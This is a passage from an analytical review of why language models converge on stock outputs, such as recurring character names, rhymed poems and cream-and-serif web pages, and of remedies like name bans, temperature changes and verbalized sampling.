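| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Sharpening the base model's distribution, as typicality bias would, can't produce this pattern alone, because it only boosts outputs that were already the most likely. Something else must first make Elias likely after a request for a story.

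Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small number of examples, combined with powerful training methods, had a disproportionate effect. The rising percentages fit that conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. For DPO, the researchers counted only the preferred answer in each pair, but the method learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If the eleven words were just as common in the rejected answers, the 8.0% would not make the model more likely to use them. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own new answers, so the stories in the dataset may not be the ones that affected the model.

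The percentages also cover every kind of request, and many of the stories are fan fiction about existing characters, where a lighthouse keeper would be out of place. The relevant figure for the prompt "Write a story" is how often the stock words appear in answers to requests with equally little detail, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose 2,000 of the stories answered such requests and 1,000 of those contained the stock words. The words could still be in fewer than 4% of all the stories, but a model that matched frequencies would use them half the time when the prompt gave no details. Frequency could therefore still explain the stock words, but it would be their frequency in post-training answers to such requests rather than in pretraining text.

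Sampling stories from each public version of Olmo 3, starting with the base model, would show at what point in training the lighthouse begins to appear. Retraining the model without the 3,053 stories would test whether they are responsible.

### Avoidance or inheritance

Hamilton and Mimno conjecture that these stories dominate because training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual material, leaving a few bland stories as the safest choice. When they sorted the post-training stories by topic, they found a great deal of fan fiction based on Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, along with crude humour and adult content. Olmo seldom writes such things when asked for a story.

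Avoidance may well remove some alternatives, but it doesn't explain why a model would prefer a lighthouse to a bakery. For the 3,053 stories that contain the stock words to make up 88.3% of what remained, training would have to rule out about 96% of all the stories and keep every one of those 3,053. Nor are they uniformly safe, since some are fan fiction or toilet humour. The highest rate of stock words, 22.8%, does come from a safety dataset, as the conjecture would predict, but that dataset contributed only 101 stories.

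Models may also inherit stock characters from other models, though this doesn't explain where the characters' names first came from. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes models that other researchers had fine-tuned on text written by Claude Sonnet. These models produced a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" across five unrelated subjects, because Claude had used her as its standard fictional expert. Olmo 3's developers also used answers from other companies' models, which may be how Elara became so common in its post-training stories.

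Brzozowski and Chung also asked nine versions of Claude for fictional experts, 30 times each. The name Elena Vasquez, which had replaced Dr. Rodriguez, appeared in 66% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but in only 6% of those from Sonnet 4.6. The researchers attribute the decline to active suppression by the developer. New training data could also have caused it unintentionally, and 6% of 30 answers is only about two. Still, because the default almost disappeared within a year, it is unlikely to be a fixed consequence of web text.

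Stock names are spreading into web text. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, hardly anyone searched Google for "Elias Thorne" before late 2025, and the character now appears in self-published books and on fake news sites. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 papers attributed to nonexistent journals on Zenodo, a research repository, and the most common author name was Elena Vasquez. If developers train on such pages, exposure could reinforce defaults that it didn't create.

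### What takes a banned name's place

An obvious fix is to forbid the overused names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this and several other methods on 20 models and model variants, which wrote 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five objects, given as pictures or words. The researchers measured the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N named characters, that chance is

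Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

With no special instructions it averaged 7.3%, and for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it was 18.8%. In English, Spanish and German, none of the models' five most frequent names was among the top five in the official birth registers. In French, Leo led both lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of the models' characters and only 0.7% of births. Birth registers don't measure how often a name occurs in text, so this is only indirect evidence against the frequency account.

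The researchers then told each model not to use its own 20 most frequent names. New favourites took over:

| Model | Favourite before the ban | Favourite after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber | Hemlock |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias | Veyra |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara | Zog |

A version of Gemma that its developers had trained to avoid overused words settled on the name Fitzwilliam. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. Their figures show that names became much less concentrated, which contradicts their statement that the new names concentrate "just as heavily". The chance of a match fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%, and the leading name's average share fell from over 20% to 8%.

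The ban's greater drawback was that it made the names less natural. The share of names in English stories that appear in the US register fell from 52% to 20%, and the corresponding share in German fell from 43% to 9%. Simply shifting probability from the favourite names to the runners-up would not obviously produce so many invented names, so a list of forbidden names may instead act as a request for something exotic. Llama 3.3 70B's results support this explanation. It named characters in only 12% of its stories without a ban list, but with one it used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names had no measurable effect.

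In the researchers' own method, a model proposes several sets of names and a program rejects the overused ones. This cut the average chance of a match to 0.4% and kept the names closer to ordinary ones. But when the researchers left out the five objects, the stories resembled each other whatever the characters' names.

### Poems that rhyme against instructions

Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) found in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually wrote poems in rhymed four-line stanzas with an iambic metre, which alternates unstressed and stressed syllables. When they asked GPT-4 for a limerick, which has five lines and a bouncier rhythm, it wrote five of these stanzas instead.

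Heuser's *Cultural Collapse* (2025) compared this habit with historical verse, using 12,293 poems from the Chadwyck-Healey collections by poets born between 1600 and 2000. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and the Allen Institute wrote 15,018 poems in response to 22 prompts. Software counted a poem as rhymed if at least 40% of its lines rhymed exactly, a rule that agreed well with human labels.

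| Poems | Share that rhyme |
|---|---|
| Before the late nineteenth century | 84–91% |
| Late nineteenth century | 70% |
| Early twentieth century | 14% |
| Postwar poets | 4% |
| Models, rhyme not mentioned | 95% |
| Models, asked for unrhymed verse | 53% |

By this measure, the models' default is more conservative than poetry in any of these periods, though only by a few points in the strictest ones. The prompts may account for some of that small gap, since two of the six that don't mention rhyme ask for four-line stanzas or lines in groups of two, which suggests a traditional form. The gap with modern poetry is far too large for the prompts to explain. It may exist partly because Heuser's recent poems come from published poets, and ordinary people asked for a poem might rhyme much more often.

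The 53% includes failures on prompts that say the poem must not rhyme and on prompts that only imply this by asking for blank verse, which is unrhymed by definition, or for the style of Walt Whitman. Every model family except ChatGPT rhymed when asked for blank verse, which suggests that they didn't know the term. When asked for unrhymed verse, Gemini Pro rhymed 88% of the time, Olmo 2 83%, the Claude models 50%, the ChatGPT models 36% and Llama 3.1 25%.

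To check whether the training data could be responsible, Heuser searched Olmo 2's training text for known poems and tested which ones the closed models had memorised. The poems that turned up didn't rhyme noticeably more often than the others. This rules out the version of the frequency account in which the data contain mostly the rhymed part of the canon. But the search didn't count copies of each poem or cover song lyrics, greeting cards or amateur verse, so rhyme could still dominate the verse the models were trained on.

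Better evidence comes from Heuser's comparison of the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1. Heuser gave each model the first five lines of historical poems to complete and discarded completions that appeared memorized. For postwar poems, about 10% of the base model's completions rhymed, compared with about 60% of the post-trained model's. The base model had therefore largely learned the decline of rhyme from its pretraining text, and post-training reversed it. Heuser attributes this to training for helpfulness, which may favour forms that users find pleasing. However, comparing these two versions can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning, and the base model may have treated the instruction to complete the poem as more text to continue.

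Although sharpening favours likelier outputs, it can turn a 10% minority of rhymed poems into a majority, because it acts on individual poems and the result depends on how each category's probability is spread among them. Suppose the base model's rhymed 10% consists of ten possible poems at 1% each, and its unrhymed 90% consists of 900 poems at 0.1% each. Squaring every probability gives the rhymed poems a total of 10 × 0.01² = 0.001 and the unrhymed ones 900 × 0.001² = 0.0009. After rescaling, 53% of the output rhymes. Rhyme restricts how a line can end, so each rhymed poem may well be more predictable than an unrhymed one, but nobody has measured whether the difference is large enough. Stock stories could gain in the same way if they are more alike than other stories. Typicality bias could then help to explain both cases, as long as the base model already gave stock stories and rhymed poems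 some probability.

A model can know many rhymes and still default to a small share of them. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, covering 15 forms and 248 subjects. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in 1,442 human poems. Part of this gap comes from sample size, because a larger collection contains more pairs that occur only once or twice, which raises the share of the top 1%.

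As with the stories, some habits are common to all the models and others belong to one family. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of poems by Google's Gemma models and in no more than 2% of any other model's. Mistral's Ministral models opened 17% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

### A more diverse past

Heuser found that models describe literary history as less white and less male than it was, which a simple preference for tradition would not predict. Heuser asked twelve models to imagine being an editor at the publisher Random House who, after a loss of records, must recall which authors the company published in a given year. About 50% of the 43,876 authors they listed were white, whereas the true figure for 1950 to 2000 was 90% to 95%. A similar request about English-language fiction since 1800 produced 113,869 names, and in most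 models' lists 90% to 100% were women, compared with a historical share of 40% to 50%.

These numbers probably don't describe what models do when nobody mentions identity. The prompt asked for each author's race and offered "White", "Black" and "Person of Color" as options, which could easily lead a model to include all three. When Toro Isaza and Kopp made open requests for books, 78% of the authors were white and 41% were women.

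Heuser describes both the rhymes and the author lists as "idealization", meaning that models produce a more perfect version of culture than has ever existed. The term fits both results but is little help in predicting others, because it covers both an old-fashioned verse form and present-day values. A simpler reading is that post-training rewards answers people are likely to approve of, and many people approve of both tidy verse and inclusive lists. Heuser compared base and post-trained models only on poems, so nobody knows whether post-training also changes the author lists. The lists do show that a model can depart from its data in a direction that neither exposure nor traditional prestige would predict.

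### People who write with models

People who use these models can edit or ignore the output, so their work need not be as uniform as the models' own. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI to people working without it. The studies measured how similar different people's ideas, texts or designs were to each other, some by using embeddings and others by asking experts to judge the range of meanings.

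People who used AI produced work that was more alike, but the effect was small. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random score from the AI condition would show more similarity than one from the other condition about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The result held up in several checks, including one for journals' tendency to publish positive findings.

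Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a set problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in looser exercises, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. This is a little surprising, since a model's own defaults are most visible when the request is loose. People may rely more on the model's suggestions when they face a specific problem, because anyone can list odd uses for a paperclip without help.

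A few of the studies gave people a new task after they had stopped using AI and found that their ideas were still more alike. Others compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common and found a small decline in variety, though other things also changed over those years. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat both findings as tentative. They also stress that individual work can improve while becoming more like everyone else's, and that a subtle effect may matter when millions of people use similar systems. More users would spread the effect to more work, but would not make any two people's work more alike. That would require feedback, such as people or models learning from the more uniform work.

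The convergence may also be hard to notice for a teacher or editor who checks only for repeated phrases. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models make people's wording more varied but their ideas more similar, and they tested this on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. Karouzos and colleagues found the same combination in Olmo 3's stories.

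## Web design: one default look replaced by another

A language model makes a web page by writing code that sets the fonts, colours and layout. If the user doesn't specify these, the page gets a default look. Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025) describes the look that models produced in November 2025 as purple gradients on white, little animation, and text in Inter, a font common on websites. Inter is a sans-serif font, so its letters lack serifs, the small finishing strokes seen in most printed books.

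Anthropic attributes this look to "distributional convergence", meaning that designs that work everywhere and offend nobody dominate the web pages in the training data, so a model given no directions tends to choose them. This applies the pretraining-exposure account to fonts and colours. It is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report how often particular fonts or colours appear in its data.

Anthropic's remedy was a "skill", a file of instructions that the model loads only when a task calls for it. One set forbids Inter, Roboto, Open Sans, Lato and the fonts built into operating systems. It recommends others, including the serifs Playfair Display, Crimson Pro and Newsreader. A longer set also forbids purple gradients and predictable layouts. It ends by warning that the model still tends to settle on Space Grotesk, which Anthropic describes as a "different local maximum". Space Grotesk is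 another sans-serif, and the first set recommends it.

### From purple to cream

Anthropic launched Claude Design, a product that makes websites and slides, on 17 April 2026. Valiukas recorded the traffic between his browser and the service and read its instructions (*Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*). The instructions forbid heavy use of gradients, rounded boxes with a coloured left edge, and overused fonts, which now include the serif Fraunces as well as Inter and Roboto.

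Valiukas asked for a website for a fictional surf-retreat business in Portugal without mentioning colours or fonts. The model's design complied with the ban on Fraunces but used another serif, Instrument Serif, for the headlines, with a palette of bone, ink and terracotta. This was only one session, though, and warm colours suit a beach business.

By June the look was familiar enough for *The New Yorker* to describe it. Pixel Envy's *The Claude Aesthetic* quotes the magazine's Kyle Chayka on the beige and cream backgrounds, rusty orange accents and large italic serifs of pages made with Claude Design. Chayka also noticed widely spaced subheadings and bars of text like cable news tickers.

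Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, gives nearly the same description of the model's "consistent default house style": cream backgrounds, serif headlines in fonts such as Georgia, Fraunces and Playfair, single words in italics, and a terracotta or amber accent. The guide says this style suits magazines, hotels and portfolios but is a poor fit for dashboards, finance and healthcare. It also says the model needs less prompting than earlier ones to avoid a generic look. Both can be true, because the model's pages can look distinctive next to the old purple ones and still resemble each other.

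### Why serifs suggest prestige

A font can gain prestige from the things people usually see it on, though it is not a prestige source in the way an honoured novel is. In WIRED's *AI Has Come for Serif Fonts*, the designer Keya Vadgama traces serifs to calligraphy and describes them as a sign of human work. Ali Qadeer, who chairs graphic design at the Ontario College of Art and Design, says the public associates them with scholarship. He also says that Claude's slightly brown background resembles a book page, and that people tend to trust print.

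Some critics call the style "tasteslop", meaning design that is only superficially sophisticated. The designer Yitong Zhang compares it to "premium mediocre", the blogger Venkatesh Rao's term for a popular kind of imitation luxury. The look therefore has signs of prestige but little approval from people who judge design professionally. Those signs could still influence training. If raters prefer a page because it resembles a book, preference tuning will favour that resemblance even if no designer admires the result. Showing raters the same page in a serif and a sans-serif font would test for this preference.

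### Three possible causes

Vadgama and Qadeer mainly explain why AI companies choose serifs for their own products. Qadeer is certain that the choice is "an effort to soften people up". Even if that is right about the companies, it doesn't explain why a model would put serifs on a user's accounting software. WIRED also asked Claude for an explanation, and it cited trust, authority and "literary seriousness". But a model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, so the answer is poor evidence about its training.

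Product instructions may be one cause of the look, but they can't be the only one. Anthropic's guide describes it as a default of the model itself, including for developers who write their own instructions. Claude Design's instructions partly favoured a different look, since they specified Helvetica, a sans-serif, and whites with almost no colour when nothing else guided the design. Instructions could also have had an indirect effect. The 2025 instructions recommended several serifs, and pages made under those instructions may have ended up in the training data of later models, though nobody has shown that this happened.

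The timing makes training choices a stronger candidate. Anthropic described the purple look in November 2025. About five months later, Muzli's *Claude Design, One Week In* reported cream backgrounds, Fraunces-like serifs and terracotta as the defaults of Claude Opus 4.7, the model behind Claude Design at launch. The web's mix of fonts can't have changed that much in that time. Zhang attributes the change to somebody at the AI companies who "is trying to get these models to be good at design". A reward for tasteful pages could have produced the cream look, much as aesthetic scorers gave image generators their polish. New pretraining data could also have contributed, particularly if it contained many pages written by other models.

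The third possibility is Anthropic's branding. Creative Bloq's *Why AI brands are obsessed with serif fonts* points out that Claude's interface and advertisements use serifs. Anthropic also notes, in the September 2026 version of its design skill, that the terracotta accent is often close to #D97757, the accent colour in Claude's interface. Terracotta is fashionable, but a model would be unlikely to learn so close a match from the web at large. Anthropic's pages may have been in the training data, or the employees who chose examples may have shared the company's taste. In either case branding would have had its effect through training, so the two explanations are compatible.

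### Fifteen models and 160 briefs

Complaints about cream backgrounds are mostly about one company's models. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen models from ten developers, along with human designers. All the researchers work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for interface design and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

The 160 briefs cover 80 tasks, such as a settings page or a dashboard, each written for two different kinds of business. One asks for a mortgage application form for a brand called Hearthline and supplies the borrower's name, address, income and down payment. No brief mentions colours, fonts or layout. Each model produced one page per brief, and human designers made pages for the same briefs by adapting published designs.

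The researchers wrote yes-or-no criteria for each brief to test whether a page did its job. On the mortgage form, for example, any loan amount shown must equal the price minus the down payment. To measure how similar two pages were, software split each page into parts such as menus, tables and panels, turned a picture of each part into an embedding, and matched similar parts across the pages. The researchers adjusted the embeddings to reflect changes in structure, such as a missing or reordered element, but not changes in wording, spacing or colour theme. Structure counts for 90% of the final similarity score and the colour palette for 10%.

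The score matches human judgement fairly well. Reviewers labelled 100 pairs of pages as either two distinct designs or a rehash of one. For a random pair from each group, the score rates the rehash as more similar about 85% of the time. In a separate comparison, some language models matched human judgements more often than the score did, but the best of them scored pages less consistently when the researchers altered a page step by step.

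The table gives distinctiveness (1 minus similarity) for selected models. The first column compares a model's pages with those that other companies' models made for the same brief. The second compares the two pages the model made, one for each version of a task.

| Designs by | Distinct from other models' pages | Distinct from its own other page | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.646 | 0.472 | 99.1% |
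| Grok 4.7 | 0.643 | 0.603 | 97.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.579 | 0.634 | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.558 | 0.589 | 98.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.547 | 0.615 | 96.8% |
| All fifteen models | 0.592 | 0.581 | 97.2% |
| People | 0.764 | 0.902 | 98.0% |

The models met the briefs about as well as people did, but their pages resembled one another more than they resembled the human pages. A model's design also changed little when the business changed. A model's pages for two unrelated tasks had an average distinctiveness of 0.811, so the low figures in the second column don't mean that it makes the same page for every task.

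GPT-6 Astra's pages differ most from other models' pages and least from each other, so it has a recognisable style that it repeats. Across the fifteen models, how much a model's pages differed from other models' pages was essentially unrelated to how much they differed from each other (a correlation of −0.13). A developer could therefore move its model well away from the common look without making its pages any more varied.

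The 0.764 compares people with models, not people with each other, and would be just as high if all the designers had copied one template that no model uses. The 0.902 compares human pages with each other, but they came from several designers, and Rusia and colleagues didn't measure how much any one designer repeats. Two pages by the same model are therefore being compared with two pages that may be by different people. The designers could also browse libraries of finished work, which the models couldn't, and this may explain some of the gap. Giving the models the same libraries would show how much.

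Distinctive pages aren't always better, either. Seed 1.6 Flash, one of eighteen models the researchers added later, scored 0.810 for distinctiveness against the original fifteen, higher than the human designers, but met only 73.7% of the criteria. Some of its pages may be unusual because they are wrong. A conventional settings page is often easier to use than an original one, but the benchmark doesn't score ease of use, and none of the published criteria for the mortgage form tests how quickly a person could use the page.

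The benchmark also reveals little about the Claude look itself, because changing a page's palette from purple to cream while keeping its layout could move the score by at most 0.1. The two Claude models ranked twelfth and thirteenth of the fifteen for distinctiveness from other companies' models, which suggests that their page layouts are fairly ordinary. The sameness that Rusia and colleagues measured is therefore mostly in layout, which a ban on certain fonts and colours would not change.

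### What happens after a ban

Anthropic warns in its guide that a general instruction such as "don't use cream" tends to move Opus 4.8 to "a different fixed palette rather than producing variety". Whether a ban has this effect depends on how often the model uses each of its other looks. For example, two models might both use their most common look 90% of the time. In the first, each further look is a tenth as likely as the one before it: 9%, 0.9% and so on. In the second, ten other looks have a 1% chance each. If a ban removes the most common look and the other probabilities grow in proportion, the first model will use its next look 90% of the time, while the second will use each of its ten remaining looks 10% of the time.

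| | Share of top look before ban | Chance two pages match | Share of top look after ban | Chance two pages match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline | 90% | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| Even remainder | 90% | 81% | 10% | 10% |

The ban gives the first model a new cliché and leaves its range just as narrow, but it works very well on the second. Anthropic's description of Opus 4.8 fits the first model. Character names fell somewhere in between, since banning the favourites made matches rarer but the names stranger. A real ban also adds its own wording to the prompt. An instruction to avoid generic fonts may steer a model towards fonts described as distinctive in its training data, and many designers may have used that word for the same few serifs.

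The evidence that bans fail in this way is mostly testimony. Anthropic has presumably seen many web pages made by Claude, but its guide doesn't report how often different palettes appeared with and without a ban. Muzli presents the same advice as something users worked out for themselves. But its example of a better instruction, which specifies silver-grey tones, square lettering and corners rounded by 4 pixels, closely matches the one in Anthropic's guide, so Muzli's version probably isn't independent confirmation.

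The lists of forbidden clichés have grown. An earlier version of the skill, copied in *Frontend Design*, lists three looks common in AI-generated design: cream with serifs and terracotta, near-black with one bright accent, and a newspaper-like layout with thin rules. By September the list had five entries, with the new ones covering identical rounded cards with soft grey shadows and small habits such as labels in spaced capitals and arrows after link text. The September version also discourages putting a single headline word in italics. The guide for Opus 4.8 still includes the old ban on Inter and purple gradients, although that model's usual fault is cream and serifs. OpenAI publishes similar instructions for GPT-5.5 in *Frontend prompt instructions*.

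Anthropic recommends two alternatives to simply banning the default look. In the first, the user specifies the page's exact look, down to the colour codes. This reliably removes the cream background, but the variety then comes from the user. In the second, the model proposes four visual directions, each with a background, an accent colour and a typeface, and the user chooses one before the model builds anything. According to the guide, these proposals differ meaningfully from one run to the next.

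The September skill adds a check that doesn't need the user. The model drafts a plan, considers what it would produce for a similar brief, and revises anything that would come out the same. The skill also suggests keeping notes on earlier designs where storage is available. Without them, a model that starts each session with no record of the others can't check whether it used cream for the last three clients, which a human designer would remember.

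## Widening the range without retraining

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can reword a prompt, and many systems also let them change the sampling settings. Temperature, the obvious setting to try when a model's answers are too alike, made little difference in several of the studies described earlier.

### Why a higher temperature does little

Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, including those that make no sense at that point in the text. Suppose post-training has left a model with one answer at 99%, nine other good answers at 0.1% each, and 100,000 nonsensical tokens that share the last 0.1%.

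| Temperature | Favourite | Nine other good answers | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 95% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 5.8% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 2.5% | 89% |

Each nonsensical token gains only a little probability, but there are so many that the good alternatives never reach 6%. Long answers do worse because one bad token can spoil the rest.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that real models have distributions of roughly this shape. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which keeps answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. The usual way to limit nonsense is to discard improbable tokens before sampling, for example by keeping only the 50 most probable. In a test that asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random US state, a rule given the number of valid tokens at each step could produce every state equally often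 with no errors, but none of the standard rules set the cut-off correctly. For stories, even the best cut-off excluded good continuations or let in bad ones, because the two were mixed together in the ranking. Another model judged which continuations were good, so the exact boundary between good and bad is uncertain.

Raising the temperature increases variety more in some models than in others. Thennal D K and Hatzel tested an Olmo model that had been through SFT but not preference tuning, and found that the self-similarity score of its stories fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1. The other models barely changed. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports gains in variety up to a temperature of 2, but having a model think in a mixture of languages at temperature 1 gave about as much variety as thinking in English at 2.

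Output can also become more varied without matching the variety in the training text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) describes an Olmo model that needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training text. At that temperature, its output still followed a different distribution from the training text, and the quality was worse.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

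Zhang and colleagues, who trace mode collapse to raters' preference for typical text, propose a remedy that needs only a new prompt. In verbalized sampling, they instruct the model to sample five possible responses at random from the full distribution and give each a numerical probability. In a variant, they instruct it to sample from the tails, with each response's probability below 0.10. The user's request, such as a short story about a bear, follows the instruction unchanged.

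The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. For "name a US state", that response is a single state, perhaps California. When the prompt requests states with their probabilities, the typical response is a whole table, so the model can give the same table every time and still offer many states. Zhang and colleagues argue that the probabilities in such a table should approximate the distribution learned in pretraining. This claim is less secure, because the model writes the probabilities as ordinary text and doesn't read them off its internal values.

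In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of direct requests. The researchers used 100 prompts for each genre and collected 30 responses per prompt, five per call. One prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". The paper's three examples from direct requests all open with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the openings are about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses during a set.

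People also noticed the difference. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The standard prompt lowered quality somewhat, mainly in the smaller models. Versions that added reasoning or spread the requests over several turns avoided this drop in the larger models.

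Verbalized sampling also restored much of the variety that Tulu 3's poems had lost in training. After DPO, the poems had 66.8% of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling and 23.8% with direct requests. The paper describes this as recovering the base model's diversity, though a third of it was still missing. The comparison also favours verbalized sampling a little, because a model writing five answers in one reply can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them.

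### How much the probabilities add

A plain list has the same advantage, so it is the better comparison. Zhang and colleagues asked 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, collecting 100 answers per question with every method. These are averages across models:

| Request | Share of right answers found | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 10% | 100% |
| Plain list | 64% | 96% |
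| Verbalized sampling | 67% | 96% |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 71% | 96% |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list. Part of that gain is due to the test's design, since each list had 20 entries. If a question has 50 right answers, one list of 20 different ones covers 40% of them. Adding probabilities to the list helped more with poems and stories, where people saw little difference between direct requests and plain lists.

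In an independent comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that asking for probabilities added little or made things worse. On simple questions with a known set of answers, GPT-4o's first 50 answers covered 90% of the set when the prompt asked only for every possible answer. Coverage fell to 84% when the prompt also asked for probabilities, and to 69% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 89%, 90% and 79%. The plain request also did best on open-ended prompts, where the score takes quality into account.

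Asking for a long list can make the answers worse. Liu and colleagues found that answers were shorter and scored lower for quality when a model had to give them all at once, and that the later entries were the weakest. This probably matters more to someone who wants five good short stories than to someone who wants reading suggestions.

### What the states test restores

The US-states test compares the probability a model gives each state with how often that state appears in text. Zhang and colleagues counted state names in RedPajama, an open collection of about 900 million web documents. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet for all the states with their probabilities and averaged ten replies. The averages were close to the web frequencies, with a KL divergence of 0.12 (0 would be a perfect match), but direct requests for a state kept returning the same few.

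This method restores variety without removing exposure bias. A state that people write about ten times as often as another should still come up about ten times as often, whereas an even-handed choice would give each of the 50 states a 2% chance. If the method works the same way for novels, *To Kill a Mockingbird* would go from nearly the only answer to a very common one, and a little-known novel would stay rare.

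The match also doesn't prove that the model has access to its pretraining frequencies. RedPajama is only a stand-in for Anthropic's private training data, and a model could produce a close match by giving large, famous states high numbers. The tail version of the prompt might reduce exposure bias more, because it instructs the model to give improbable answers. Lowering the probability limit increased diversity in the writing tasks, but the researchers didn't check whether less famous works or authors replaced the usual ones.

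### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, July 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 separate calls. When the percentages were reversed, it switched to B. The model evidently used the percentages only to work out which answer should be more common.

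Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. Banning a model's usual fonts or names similarly leads to new defaults. At temperature 0, the log-probabilities of the top two answers differed by more than 14 for some target distributions, making the first answer over a million times as likely as the second (e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million). Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

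The researchers measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Eight ways of asking for one answer per call, including step-by-step reasoning, had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52. When the model instead described the whole distribution in one reply, the error was 0.03, whether it gave probabilities or a list of examples.

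The 0.03 isn't very informative, because the prompt stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. A test on 100 American survey questions is better evidence, since the prompt didn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 descriptions of people, collected one answer for each, and compared the totals with real survey results. The error was 0.46. Asking the model directly how the public would answer cut the error to 0.22, which is still far from accurate.

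Other studies report the same gap. In *CogGym* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions of how people would respond to text-based experiments had a median divergence of 0.11 from the human results, compared with 0.29 for its sampled answers. Each comparison used only ten samples, so some of the difference is sampling noise. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found descriptions more accurate for most general-purpose models, although models that were good at one method tended to be good at the other. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B suggested a very narrow set of destinations when asked for one trip at a time, at both temperatures tested, but described a broad range in a single reply. That study judged the samples against the description, so it shows that the description is more varied but not that it is more accurate.

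### Whether the findings conflict

Jang and colleagues' result supports verbalized sampling because it explains why single requests fail and why a description can succeed. They call their own description method structurally identical to verbalized sampling, and the two performed about equally well on the survey questions. The result also implies that the collapse is likely to return if a model writes five suggestions with probabilities and then has to pick one itself, so a random-number generator or the user should choose instead.

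Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing only how people use a finished model. But they tested only one such change, stopping the model from reasoning before it answers, which doesn't support so broad a conclusion. They didn't ask the model for lists or distributions, so their results can't show that such requests fail.

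The studies do agree about how training affects a single answer. When Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, the average sampling error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. They too expect a lasting fix to require a different training objective. Verbalized sampling avoids the problem for people who know to use it, but someone who simply asks for a good book still gets the usual recommendation.

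### Adding randomness from outside

If a model can't choose randomly, ordinary software can do it instead. Jang and colleagues tried this on the survey questions by randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the personal description. The error fell from 0.46 to 0.36. On open-ended tasks, rewording the question between calls raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.98, equivalent to about 2.7 times as many effective answers. Changing only the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

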